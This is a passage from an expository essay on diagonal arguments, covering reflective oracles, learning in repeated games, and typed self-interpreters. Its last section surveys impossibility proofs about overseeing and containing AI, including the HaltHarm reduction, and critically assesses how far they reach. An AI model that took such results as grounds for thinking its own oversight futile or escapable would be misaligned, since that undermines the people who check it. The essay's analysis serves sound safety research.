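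*Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025) gives a version of the proof for games without a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In these games each player tries both to forecast and to defy the other's forecast, whereas Scriven's contest gave each side only one of these roles. The proof requires players to choose definite moves rather than randomise, because randomising can create an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has one in which each player plays every move a third of the time.

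Habryka says that a stronger player "diagonalizes" a weaker one by predicting everything it will do, including its reactions, and exploiting this. He traces the word to Vladimir_Nesov's 2012 post on the diagonal step. A commenter objected that Habryka had the roles reversed, since it is the agent being predicted that diagonalises against the predictor. In the halting proof, for example, the program c diagonalises and the predictor P fails. Habryka accepted the narrower meaning but still wanted a word for modelling opponents to get round their predictions, which poker players call "leveling". Predicting an opponent is easy to confuse with making the opponent's prediction wrong, because a winning player often does both. If B plays rock because it expects A to play scissors, and A predicts this and plays paper, then A has exploited its prediction of B and also made B's prediction wrong.

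In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore imagined two players that are Turing machines and exchange their codes before a game. He said that a universal machine can predict the opposing machine, but cannot do so perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game" (quoted in Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, *Reflective Oracles*, 2015). If each machine runs the other's code, for instance, neither ever finishes. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

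Fallenstein and colleagues add that a halting oracle would not help. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts, which no program can do in every case. A player with one could predict any ordinary program, but the opponent may have the oracle too, and the oracle does not work on programs that use it.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that rational players who can't read each other's code cannot always learn to predict each other by playing many times. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem with the game of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ.

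The theorem assumes that the players repeat the game indefinitely, that they always take the action with the highest expected payoff given their beliefs about the opponent, and that a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, alters the payoffs. A rational player has a reason to randomise only when heads and tails look equally good. The random change makes the probability of an exact tie zero, so both players choose a definite side in every round. If they had learned to predict each other, the player about to lose would switch. So they either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions, and they don't reach a Nash equilibrium.

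### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

If a forecast can be a probability p, the natural way to reverse it is to replace p with 1 − p, which leaves 1/2 unchanged. But announcing 1/2 doesn't always work, because a program can print 0 whenever the announced probability of a 1 is 1/2 or more, and print 1 otherwise. No announcement is correct for this program, because its response jumps at 1/2, as the reaction of Scriven's voters does.

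Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the jump with a "reflective oracle", which never announces the probability. It answers only questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where p is a fraction. M can toss coins and can put questions to the same oracle, including questions about M itself. If M is certain to halt with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
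- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and may choose at random.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a question.

Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

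| Chance of a yes (q) | Chance that M outputs 1 | What the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | More than 1/2 | Always yes, so q = 1 | No |
| More than 1/2 | Less than 1/2 | Always no, so q = 0 | No |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Either answer | Yes |

The oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin, and M outputs each digit half the time. Asking three times and reversing the majority answer doesn't change this, since the same reasoning leaves only q = 1/2. If M asks about 0.9 instead of 1/2, the only consistent value of q is 0.1, and M outputs 1 nine times out of ten.

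The oracle also lets players predict each other. In a game of matching pennies, the first player asks the oracle whether the second plays heads with a probability greater than 1/2, and plays heads after a yes and tails after a no. The second player asks the same question about the first and plays the opposite of the answer. If the first player favoured heads, the second would always play tails, and then the first would always play tails too, which is a contradiction. Favouring tails leads to a similar contradiction, so the first player must play each side half the time. The second must do the same, or the first would always play the side that the second favours.

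This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose what to do by asking the oracle which action is better always play a Nash equilibrium. For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is also an oracle that produces it.

### Why reflective oracles exist

Programs can query the oracle about programs that query it about other programs, in infinitely many loops, so these examples don't show that it can answer every query consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that it can by using Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed point theorem to functions that return a set of values instead of a single value.

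Start with a guess about everything at once. The guess assigns a probability of a yes to every question, and a probability of outputting 1 to every program. Two rules then say which revised guesses are acceptable:

1. For a question about M and p, the new probability of a yes is 1 if the guess for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the guess for M is exactly p, any probability is acceptable.
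2. For a program M, the new probability of outputting 1 comes from looking one step ahead. If M has already halted, it is 1 or 0, depending on the output. If M makes an ordinary calculation, it is the old guess for the program that remains to be run. If M tosses a coin or asks the oracle a question, it is the average of the old guesses for the two possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities.

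A guess that is one of its own acceptable revisions is a fixed point, and its answers follow the oracle's rules.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under certain conditions. The guesses must form a compact convex set, which they do because they are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Every guess must have at least one acceptable revision, and any mixture of two acceptable revisions must also be acceptable. Finally, if a sequence of guesses approaches a limit and their revisions approach a limit too, the second limit must be an acceptable revision of the first. The last condition would fail if rule 1 demanded a definite yes or no at exactly p. (Since the lists are infinite, the proof uses a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions.)

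A graph shows how this works for the program M that does the opposite of the oracle's answer. The horizontal axis shows the probability that M outputs 1, and the vertical axis shows the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle's rules give a step that stays at 0 up to 1/2, rises vertically to 1 at that point, and then stays at 1. M's behaviour gives a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right, which crosses the step halfway up its vertical part. Without the vertical part, the line would pass through the gap without meeting the step.

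The proof also covers programs that may run for ever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.8. Its answers between those values are only partly constrained, and in effect they divide the remaining probability of 0.5 between the outputs 0 and 1.

### One function for the whole class

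This freedom makes it possible to turn partial programs into total ones. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, Eisenstat (2017) uses it to prove that programs with a reflective oracle can have an interpreter in their own class.

The theorem concerns functions that take a whole number x and return a probability g(x). Such a function is computable with the oracle if some program that can consult the oracle, given x, outputs 1 with probability g(x) and 0 otherwise, and halts with probability 1 on every input. Eisenstat proves that there is a function f(n, x), itself computable with the oracle, such that for every g computable with the oracle, some number n gives f(n, x) = g(x) for every x.

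The main step is to replace any program, even one that may not halt, with a program that halts with probability 1. The replacement never runs the original. It asks the oracle whether the original outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it outputs 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails, it narrows the range of possible probabilities to the upper half if the answer was yes, or the lower half if it was no, and repeats the process with the midpoint of that half.

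For example, suppose the original outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The first answer is yes, so the replacement outputs 1 half the time. Otherwise it asks about 0.75, gets the answer no, and outputs 0 half of the remaining time. If it continues this way, it outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7. The chance that it is still running halves with each question, so it needs two questions on average.

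If the original always halts, the replacement outputs 0 and 1 with the same probabilities. If the original sometimes runs for ever, the replacement outputs each value at least as often as the original does, and the oracle determines how the remaining probability is divided between them. To compute f(n, x), a program builds the replacement for program n and runs it on x.

The anti-interpreter d(x) = 1 − f(x, x) is in the class, so it has a code k, and f(k, k) = 1 − f(k, k). This equation has no solution if f outputs definite digits, but if f outputs probabilities, it has the solution f(k, k) = 1/2. The class still allows copying and swapping digits, but the swap has a fixed point when it acts on probabilities. A function that jumped at 1/2 would have no fixed point, so the theorem implies no program in the class can compute such a jump from the output of f.

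Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem from this result but points out that the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

### Garrabrant's topological problem

Eisenstat was answering, in terms of programs, a question about continuous functions. Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, imagines a space X of agents. Each agent observes another agent and then takes one of two actions, so its policy is a function from X to [0, 1] that gives the probability of the first action. Garrabrant asks whether X can meet three requirements:

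- Each policy is continuous, so a small change in the observed agent makes only a small change in the probability.
- A small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy.
- Every continuous policy belongs to some agent in X.

In table form, the agents label both the rows and the columns, and the rows must include every continuous function. A diagonal argument can't rule this out, although mathematicians often think at first that it must. Garrabrant explains that the argument fails because every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. If the values came from a circle instead, Lawvere's theorem would rule out such a space, because a quarter turn has no fixed point.

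*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that a slightly stronger version of the property would allow a "FairBot", an agent that cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. The same space could contain an "UnfairBot", which cooperates exactly as often as its opponent defects. If the two met, no pair of definite actions would be consistent, but both could cooperate with probability 1/2. Reflective oracles already make a true FairBot possible.

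Eisenstat found that no space solves the original problem if each policy belongs to exactly one agent and small changes in policies also correspond to small changes in agents. Such a space would provide a continuous method for choosing a fixed point of any continuous function on [0, 1], and no such method exists. A function that adds a tiny amount to x and stops at 1 has its only fixed point at 1, while one that subtracts that amount and stops at 0 has its only fixed point at 0. An arbitrarily small change to the function can therefore move the fixed point from one end of the interval to the other.

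In comments on Garrabrant's post, David Simmons ruled out complete tables on more spaces. One proof covers every space with a measure of distance, but requires a stricter form of continuity, in which a given change in the inputs has the same limit on its effect everywhere. Another uses ordinary continuity and covers a broad family of spaces that includes the line, the plane and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Both refine the argument for [0, 1] and construct a policy too sensitive to small differences between agents to be in the table.

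In 2020 McCallum announced a general negative answer, for every space on which the problem makes sense. But the proof has a gap, because it relies on a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point in a restricted collection of numbers that includes everything computable from its members. Such functions exist on a square but not on an interval. Given a continuous function f in the collection, a program can halve the interval repeatedly, each time keeping a half in which f(x) − x changes sign. Either one of the halfway points is a fixed point or the halves close in on one, and either way the fixed point is in the collection. Higuchi mentions McCallum's result but does not reproduce the proof, so the general problem still seems to be open.

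A positive answer is possible under different mathematical rules. *The Countable Reals* (2024) describes a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which a list numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on contains every sequence of numbers from [0, 1]. Cantor's argument rules out such a list in ordinary mathematics. In this universe, applying Lawvere's theorem to the list gives a short proof of Brouwer's theorem.

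### A grain of truth

With a reflective oracle, players who know each other's programs can predict each other. In a 1993 model, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who must instead learn how their opponents play. Each player begins with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities after every round, and always plays the best reply to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play in a repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the opponent's real strategy.

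It is difficult to find a class of strategies for the beliefs to cover, because the opponent is also playing a best reply, so the class must contain the best replies to beliefs about the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that meets this condition in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a particular round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be outside the class. Putnam's argument revealed a similar problem for methods of learning.

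Leike and colleagues' solution is the class of all strategies computable with one fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every ordinary computable strategy. Since the oracle completes partial programs, a list of all programs also gives a list of all strategies in the class, and a player can hold beliefs about the whole list without leaving the class. To find a best reply, a player asks the oracle which action has the higher expected payoff. The answer may be random if the payoffs are equal, but then either action is a best reply.

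Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supply the missing construction, a single strategy in the class that gives every other strategy in the class some positive weight. Players who start from these beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care mainly about the current round, each eventually shows heads about half the time.

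Players who don't know the game can get stuck with strategies they could improve. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players of matching pennies each follow a fixed routine. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins one third. Each could do better against the other's routine, but never tries because it believes that departing from its own would almost certainly leave it with nothing for ever.

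Thompson sampling solves this by making players explore. Each player picks a hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. When players do this in any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given small margin of the best reply approaches 1.

These results don't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because they cover only a countable collection of games, and a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of belonging to one of them. Exact ties are also less of a coincidence than they seem, because the oracle determines how to complete programs that might never halt, and these programs affect each player's beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this gives the oracle enough influence to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

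John Nachbar's earlier impossibility theorem fails to apply for a different reason. It assumes that for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomised strategy gives at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that their class does not meet this condition. They number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of the oracle's forecast for program t. If program t is deterministic, this strategy has zero probability of making the same move as program t in round t.

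### The price of consistency

A reflective oracle can't be an ordinary program. Its randomised answers avoid the diagonal argument only if no program can calculate their probabilities. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any given question. We could then write a program T that calculates this probability for the question "Does T output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2?" T outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Since T doesn't ask the oracle and uses no randomness, it always outputs the same digit, so the oracle must always give the same correct answer. The true probability of a yes is therefore 0 or 1, and a result within 1/3 of it is on the same side of 1/2. T then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no, which contradicts the oracle's answer being correct.

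A program can still approach a reflective oracle step by step, using a method from Leike and colleagues. At stage k, it considers only the first k questions and rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the relevant programs for k steps, rejects any set of answers that already breaks the rules, and backtracks if no acceptable refinement exists. The answers converge, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given stage. The number of possible sets of answers also grows very quickly, exceeding 10³⁰ for just ten questions.

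This result also shows that a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem. If it could, a program using the oracle that this search approaches could calculate that oracle's probabilities, and T would again produce a contradiction.

The problem is easier for a finite group of programs that ask only about one another, and only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues convert the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers. Ten questions, with at most three oracle calls per run, produce a game with 70 players.

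The rules may also allow several oracles. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can consistently always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin. The choice of oracle can matter a great deal in a game, such as one where two drivers meet on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. One consistent oracle may forecast that everyone keeps left, and another that everyone keeps right, so drivers who rely on different oracles will collide.

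The results about games therefore require all the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

Finally, knowing the correct probability may not help much to predict what a program will do. If a program always halts with a 0 or a 1 and never consults the oracle, asking the oracle about a probability of 1/2 reveals its output with certainty. But if a program asks the oracle about its own output and does the opposite, someone else who asks the same question gets an independent answer, which matches the program's output only half the time. Similarly, on the input (k, k), the interpreter f outputs 0 and 1 with the same probabilities as the anti-interpreter does on k, but separate runs of the two agree only half the time,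 so f predicts the anti-interpreter's output no better than a coin toss.

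## From 2016: total languages that interpret themselves

The diagonal argument fails for randomised answers because swapping 0 and 1 then has a fixed point. Some programming languages instead avoid the argument by not letting the anti-interpreter run on its own code. All programs in these languages halt, yet researchers have written interpreters for these programs in the same language. Since 2016, researchers have disputed whether these are interpreters in the sense of the old theorem.

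### Types that guarantee halting

A type is a label for the kind of value an expression stands for. The number 4 might have the type Number, and a program that doubles numbers might have the type Number → Number. Before a program runs, a type checker reads its text and rejects it if any part receives an input of the wrong type. For example, it would reject a program that applies the doubling program to itself.

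Much of the research on types uses the lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church invented in 1936. Its programs contain only variables, functions and applications of functions to inputs. The expression λx.e stands for the function that takes x and returns e, and f x stands for f applied to x. Running a program means repeatedly replacing a function's variable with its input. The program halts when no such step is possible, and the resulting expression is its normal form.

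Without types, some programs have no normal form. The function λx.x x applies its input to itself, and if it receives itself as input, every step produces the same expression again. The simplest type checker rejects this function because if x has type A, it must also have a type A → B to accept itself as input, and no finite type A equals A → B. Verkleij (2021) explains in *A Study In Meta* that every program that passes this checker halts, regardless of the order of its steps. A language in which every program halts is called total.

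Three stronger total languages matter here. Gödel's System T has numbers and a form of primitive recursion that can build functions as well as numbers. System F lets one program work for every type, so that λx.x can have the type "α → α for every α". System F-omega extends System F with functions from types to types.

In *Total Functional Programming*, Turner recommends a style of programming in which every program finishes. Most people thought this restriction meant that no total language could have an interpreter written in itself. Stuart states this as fact in *Impossible Programs*. McBride (2003), in *on termination*, gives the usual proof, which is for untyped total programs. McBride treats codes as whole numbers because a source file is just a big number.

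Earlier research seemed to fit this belief. According to *Self-Representation in Girard's System U*, by Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg, in 1991 Frank Pfenning and Peter Lee represented System F inside F-omega, but concluded that representing it inside System F itself "seems to be impossible". Representing F-omega required features that F-omega lacks.

### Brown and Palsberg's self-interpreter

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presented a self-interpreter for F-omega. The interpreter, called unquote, must turn the code of any program back into that program. The paper requires codes to be in normal form, so a program with steps left to run can't serve as its own code. It also requires different programs to have different codes, which rules out using a program's normal form as its code, because 3 + 5 and 8 have the same normal form.

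Their simpler method of coding puts a marker in front of every function that the program applies, as Érdi (2015) shows in slides of the same title. Suppose for simplicity that numbers are built in, and let first be the function λx.λy.x, which returns the first of two inputs. The program first 4 7 applies first to 4, then applies the result to 7. Its code is:

λm. m (m first 4) 7

The marker m is a variable with no value yet, so nothing inside the code can run. Unquote recovers the program by setting m to the function that returns its input unchanged. The markers then disappear, leaving first 4 7, which runs and returns 4.

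The two markers stand in front of functions of different types, so m must have the type "α → α for every α". The code is a function from that type to Number, the type of the original program. In general, the code of a program of type τ has a type that ends in τ, so the code's type shows the program's type. We can write the code's type as Code τ.

This coding has little use beyond recovering the program. Brown and Palsberg give a second coding with four markers, one for each way of building a larger program from smaller parts in F-omega. Each operation supplies its own values for the markers. The operation that recovers a program has the marker for an application apply one part to the other, while the operation that measures a program's size has it add the sizes of the two parts. Other operations check whether a program is a function or whether it is already in normal form.

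### Why the diagonal program fails the type check

To attack unquote, we need a program like this one:

d = λx.λy.((unquote x) x)

The program d recovers the program whose code is x and gives that program x as input. Adding λy in front serves the same purpose as adding 1, because it always produces a different expression. If d could run on its own code, the result would simplify to λy followed by that same result. Its normal form v would then have to be identical to λy.v, which is impossible because λy.v is longer than v.

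A program of type Number → Number has a code of type Code (Number → Number), which is not a number, so the type checker rejects the program's own code as input. This violates the first condition on the 1969 checklist, that rows and inputs share one set of codes.

F-omega does allow some self-application, however. Let I be the type "α → α for every α". If x has the type Code I, then unquote x has the type I and accepts an input of any type, including x. The type checker therefore accepts d when x has this type. But d then takes only inputs of type Code I, so d does not have the type I, and its code does not have the type Code I. The checker accepts both d and its code, but rejects d applied to that code.

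No other choice of type for x avoids this. Every F-omega program has a normal form, but if the checker accepted d applied to its own code, F-omega would contain a program without one. Brown and Palsberg point out that blocking this proof only "leaves open the possibility" of a self-interpreter, so they still had to build one to show that it exists.

### Recovering a program and computing its result

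Suppose codes are pieces of text. Érdi contrasts a program that turns "3 + 5" into 3 + 5 with one that turns "3 + 5" into "8". The first recovers a program from its code, while the second computes the program's result and returns that result's code. *Typed self-interpretation by pattern matching* (2011) had already distinguished "self-recognisers", which recover a program, from "self-enactors", which execute it.

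Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, adopted a similar distinction and called interpreters like their 2016 one self-recognizers. They also built a self-evaluator, which returns the code of the result, but for a language with recursive types. These types let A equal A → B, so λx.x x type-checks and the language is not total. They left open whether a total language could have a self-evaluator.

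The distinction between computing results and recovering programs does not settle the dispute. Once unquote has recovered a function, applying that function to an input gives the correct output, which is all that the old theorem requires of an interpreter. Verkleij likewise classes the theorem's interpreter with the self-recognizers. The nature of the codes matters more to the dispute than what the interpreter returns.

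### Bauer's response

In January 2016 the mathematician Andrej Bauer responded with *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*. He observed that Brown and Palsberg's conditions allow a self-interpreter for almost any total language that can express numbers and pairs, even one as weak as System T.

An easy way to do this is to code each program as a pair, made up of a number that describes the program's text and the program's normal form. The number ensures that different programs have different codes, and both parts are in normal form. The interpreter ignores the number and returns the second part, which gives the same results as the original program. It does no interpreting in the usual sense, because the program was already normalized when it was coded.

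Bauer admits that he "abused the definition" and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has good structural properties that his lacks. In a comment on the post, András Kovács adds that nothing in such a pair shows that the number describes the program next to it.

Bauer also shows that the old impossibility returns if codes are plain numbers. If unquote takes a number and returns a function of type Number → Number, the type checker has no objection to

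λx.((unquote x) x) + 1

because x is a number in both places. This program has a code too, and its output on that code would have to be 1 more than itself. Verkleij extends the result to any coding in which all codes have the same type, whether or not that type is Number. With such a coding, every function from a type to itself would have a fixed point, and adding 1 has none.

Even a few types of code are not enough. Number has level 0, and the level of a function type is one more than its input's level or equal to its output's level, whichever is higher. Number → Number then has level 1, and (Number → Number) → Number has level 2. Bauer proved that in System T the codes for programs of a given type must have a type of at least the same level. There is no highest level, so the codes must become more complicated along with the programs.

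Bauer's trick also suggests an answer to the question about self-evaluators. Verkleij turns any typed coding into a new one, in which a program's code pairs its old code with the old code of its normal form. The evaluator replaces the first part of the pair with a copy of the second. The result is the new code of the normal form, because a normal form is its own normal form. So a total language with pairs can have a self-evaluator, though Verkleij concludes that either the definition of a self-evaluator is faulty or having one means little. Requiring the evaluator to show each step would not help, since the code could already contain all the steps.

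### An interpreter that checks types itself

Interpreters for everyday languages start from text, and the text may contain type errors. Ding and Zhang therefore consider an F-omega interpreter, interp, that does its own type checking. Every expression, well typed or not, has a number as its code. Given the code of a well-typed program, interp returns the code of its normal form. Given any other code, it returns a special error value. (The value they choose doesn't have the type of a number, but any unused number would do.)

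Their proof also uses a helper called apply. Given the code of a program e and a number x, it returns the code of the expression e x. They then define

p = λx.λy.interp (apply x x)

and run p on its own code. Since p accepts any number, this passes the type checker. Let N be the normal form of the result. By the definitions of apply and interp, N must be λy followed by the code of N.

This equation is not yet a contradiction, though Ding and Zhang call it one. It describes a program that ignores its input and returns its own code, and programs in ordinary languages can do that. N only has to contain a number that stands for N, whereas in the proof with unquote, v would have to contain itself, which is impossible for a finite expression.

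Whether it can depends on the coding. F-omega has no built-in numbers, so it represents 5 as a function that applies another function five times, and 1,000 as one that does so a thousand times. N's number of symbols is therefore larger than its code. Under the usual codings, a program's code is at least as large as its number of symbols, so N can't exist. But Ding and Zhang require only that codes be in normal form and that different expressions have different codes. Any such coding still meets both conditions if two codes are exchanged so that the program that ignores its input and returns 1,000 has the code 1,000. That program then satisfies the equation for N.

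A small change repairs the proof for every coding that meets the conditions. Let q take a number x and run interp on apply x x. If the answer is the code of the number 1, q returns 0, and otherwise it returns 1. Now run q on its own code:

- If the result is 1, interp returns the code of 1, so q returns 0.
- If the result is 0, interp returns the code of 0, which differs from the code of 1, so q returns 1.

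Both cases are contradictory, so F-omega can't contain both interp and apply.

The proof therefore depends on apply. Ding and Zhang call it a "meta-level function" and compare it to joining two pieces of source code. But p contains apply, so apply has to be an F-omega program itself. It must also do more than join two codes, because its second input is a bare number. To produce the code of "q applied to 5,000", it has to compute the code of 5,000. An F-omega program can do this for ordinary source text, so the conclusion that interp is impossible is correct in that case. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose*, Greg Brown (2024) lists similar requirements for Bauer's proof that System T has no self-evaluator for ordinary numerical codes. That proof requires programs that find the code of a number, recover a number from its code, and build the code of an application.

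Without apply, the result is false. Verkleij's pairs also work with numbers, because a program can pack two numbers into one. Suppose a program's code combines the number of its text with the number of its normal form's text, with 0 as the second number for expressions with type errors. F-omega can then contain interp, which only has to unpack the code, check for a 0 and copy the second number. But apply would have to find the normal form of e x to build its code, which is the work interp was supposed to do. Ding and Zhang ask whether a cleaner definition could omit apply. The pairs show that it would need some other restriction on codes.

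An evaluator for ordinary codes is possible if its input includes a limit on how long to run. Greg Brown built one for System T that takes this limit as a second number, the "fuel", and returns the correct answer whenever the fuel is at least the number of steps the program needs. Even a condensed version is 336 kibibytes long. Every System T program halts, so some amount of fuel is enough for each one. But no System T program can calculate a sufficient amount for every program from its code, because combining such a calculation with Brown's evaluator would give the self-evaluator that Bauer ruled out.

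### What counts as an interpreter

The word "interpreter" covers several different tasks in this dispute, and the answer changes with the task:

| Codes in a total language | Recover the program | Return the code of its result |
|---|---|---|
| Types vary with the program | Possible (Brown and Palsberg) | Possible (Verkleij) |
| Plain numbers | Impossible (Bauer) | Impossible if the language can also build codes of applications |

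Bauer asked for a definition that would exclude his own example. Verkleij proposes a test: a programmer should be able to say what to do with a variable, a function and an application, and the language should then have a program that applies these instructions throughout any code. Codes with a single marker fail this test in the untyped lambda calculus, where no program can tell from such a code whether the original program is a function. The test concerns what programs can do with a code besides recover the original program, so unquote could recover every program correctly whether or not the test is passed.

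No F-omega program can read the source text of every F-omega program of type Number → Number and produce its typed code. Following such a program with unquote would give an interpreter for programs coded as plain numbers, which Bauer's theorem rules out. So F-omega can interpret its own programs only after something outside F-omega has read their text, checked their types and built their codes.

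## 2014 to 2026: impossibility proofs aimed at the oversight of AI

The F-omega interpreter works because something outside the language has already rejected the troublesome programs. An overseer of AI may have to handle any program it encounters, and since 2014 several researchers have argued that this makes complete oversight impossible.

Some of these proofs are diagonal. They build a program that runs the proposed checker on itself and then makes the checker's answer wrong, which gives a specific case where that checker fails. Others are reductions. They show that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so every checker must fail somewhere, but they don't produce the failing case.

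### Agents that try to understand themselves

In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) explains a theorem he first published in 2006. It concerns a game in which two players receive the text of a program that takes no input. Each may answer "halts" or "does not halt", or give no answer. A player wins by being right when the other is wrong. A player who is right can also win by proving both that the answer is correct and that the other player will not give it.

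The argument involves a program, S, and an agent, A. A can be any function from questions to answers, so it may be a person, a robot or a team, and it may make mistakes. Charlesworth uses the construction from the halting proof to build a program S′ about which S never gives the right answer, however well S does on other programs. If S gives no answer about S′, S′ runs forever.

Charlesworth's definition of understanding S has four parts. Working in a suitable formal system, A must be able to:

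1. prove, for every program P, either that S gives a wrong answer about P or that it does not;
2. prove what S answers about P, whenever the system contains such a proof;
3. prove that any output from S is an attempt to answer the question it received;
4. combine these results with certain basic facts about S and S′, in up to three further steps of reasoning.

By the theorem, if A can do all this, it can prove that S fails to answer correctly a halting question that A gets right, namely whether S′ halts. If A proves that S gives no wrong answer about S′, then S gives no answer at all, so S′ runs forever. If A proves that S gives a wrong answer, A can also prove which answer it is, and the opposite answer must be right.

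Now suppose that S imitates A exactly. If A understood S, then by the theorem A would answer the question about S′ correctly and S would not. This is impossible, because both give the same answer. So no agent can understand, in this sense, a program that imitates it exactly.

Charlesworth extends this to people by assuming, based on a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that simulates it accurately. The assumption rules out full self-understanding if no program can simulate a person, and the theorem rules it out if some program can. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the assumption is true.

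The formal system prevents a familiar kind of paradox, such as the one created by the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true." If the sentence were false, some human could correctly prove it, and it would be true. So it must be true, but this argument is itself a human proof of the sentence, which would make it false. Charlesworth avoids this contradiction by replacing the vague idea of a correct human proof with proofs in a fixed system.

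The first part of the definition demands so much that no program could understand even a one-line program S that always answers "halts". For every P, it would have to prove whether S is wrong about P, which means proving whether P halts. But the proof uses the definition only for P = S′, and Charlesworth mentions that the requirements on A could be much weaker. If they covered only that case, a program could easily understand the one-line S, but it still couldn't understand itself.

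The theorem doesn't set this limit on an overseer that examines a different system. It implies that an overseer that understands S this well can answer at least one halting question that S can't, though S may do better on all the others.

### Deciding whether a program will do harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which may describe the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. They define containment as having a control program that blocks every run for which Harm returns "true" and allows all others.

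Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then carries out a procedure that harms humans. Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. If a program could compute Harm correctly for every R and D, it could decide whether any T halts on any I, which is impossible.

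This is a reduction, with no diagonal step of its own. A direct diagonal proof would also work, using a program that obtains its own code, runs Harm on it, and does harm only if Harm returns "false".

HaltHarm is a single program, and no checker can be right about it on every input. This complicates the usual reply that undecidability over all programs implies nothing about one given program, since a system that accepts unlimited inputs may be undecidable by itself. For one program with one input, however, the theorem does not rule out finding the answer.

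Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate a universal Turing machine and that its language would include an operation that harms humans. These assumptions don't guarantee that the machine would resemble HaltHarm. A machine could meet both by running any program it receives and then deleting the result, without ever using the harmful operation. "Harmless" would then be the right answer for every input. The proof applies only if the outcome of an arbitrary computation can determine whether the machine does harm.

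The result also depends heavily on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Under their definition, a control program that blocked all harmful runs and a few harmless ones would not contain the machine, although it would keep people safe. They accept that approximate solutions exist and conclude that the best case is a small but positive error rate, but the theorem allows all of those errors to be unnecessary blocks.

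They reject the option of restricting the class of programs. Engineers can prove that train-scheduling software meets its specification, but a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The choice of language does not rule out verification, since every general-purpose language contains many programs that are easy to check. The input is a more serious problem, because a proof that a system is harmless needs a precise description of the world it acts on and of what counts as harm.

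After the paper attracted wide press coverage, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of AI safety.

### Systems designed to halt

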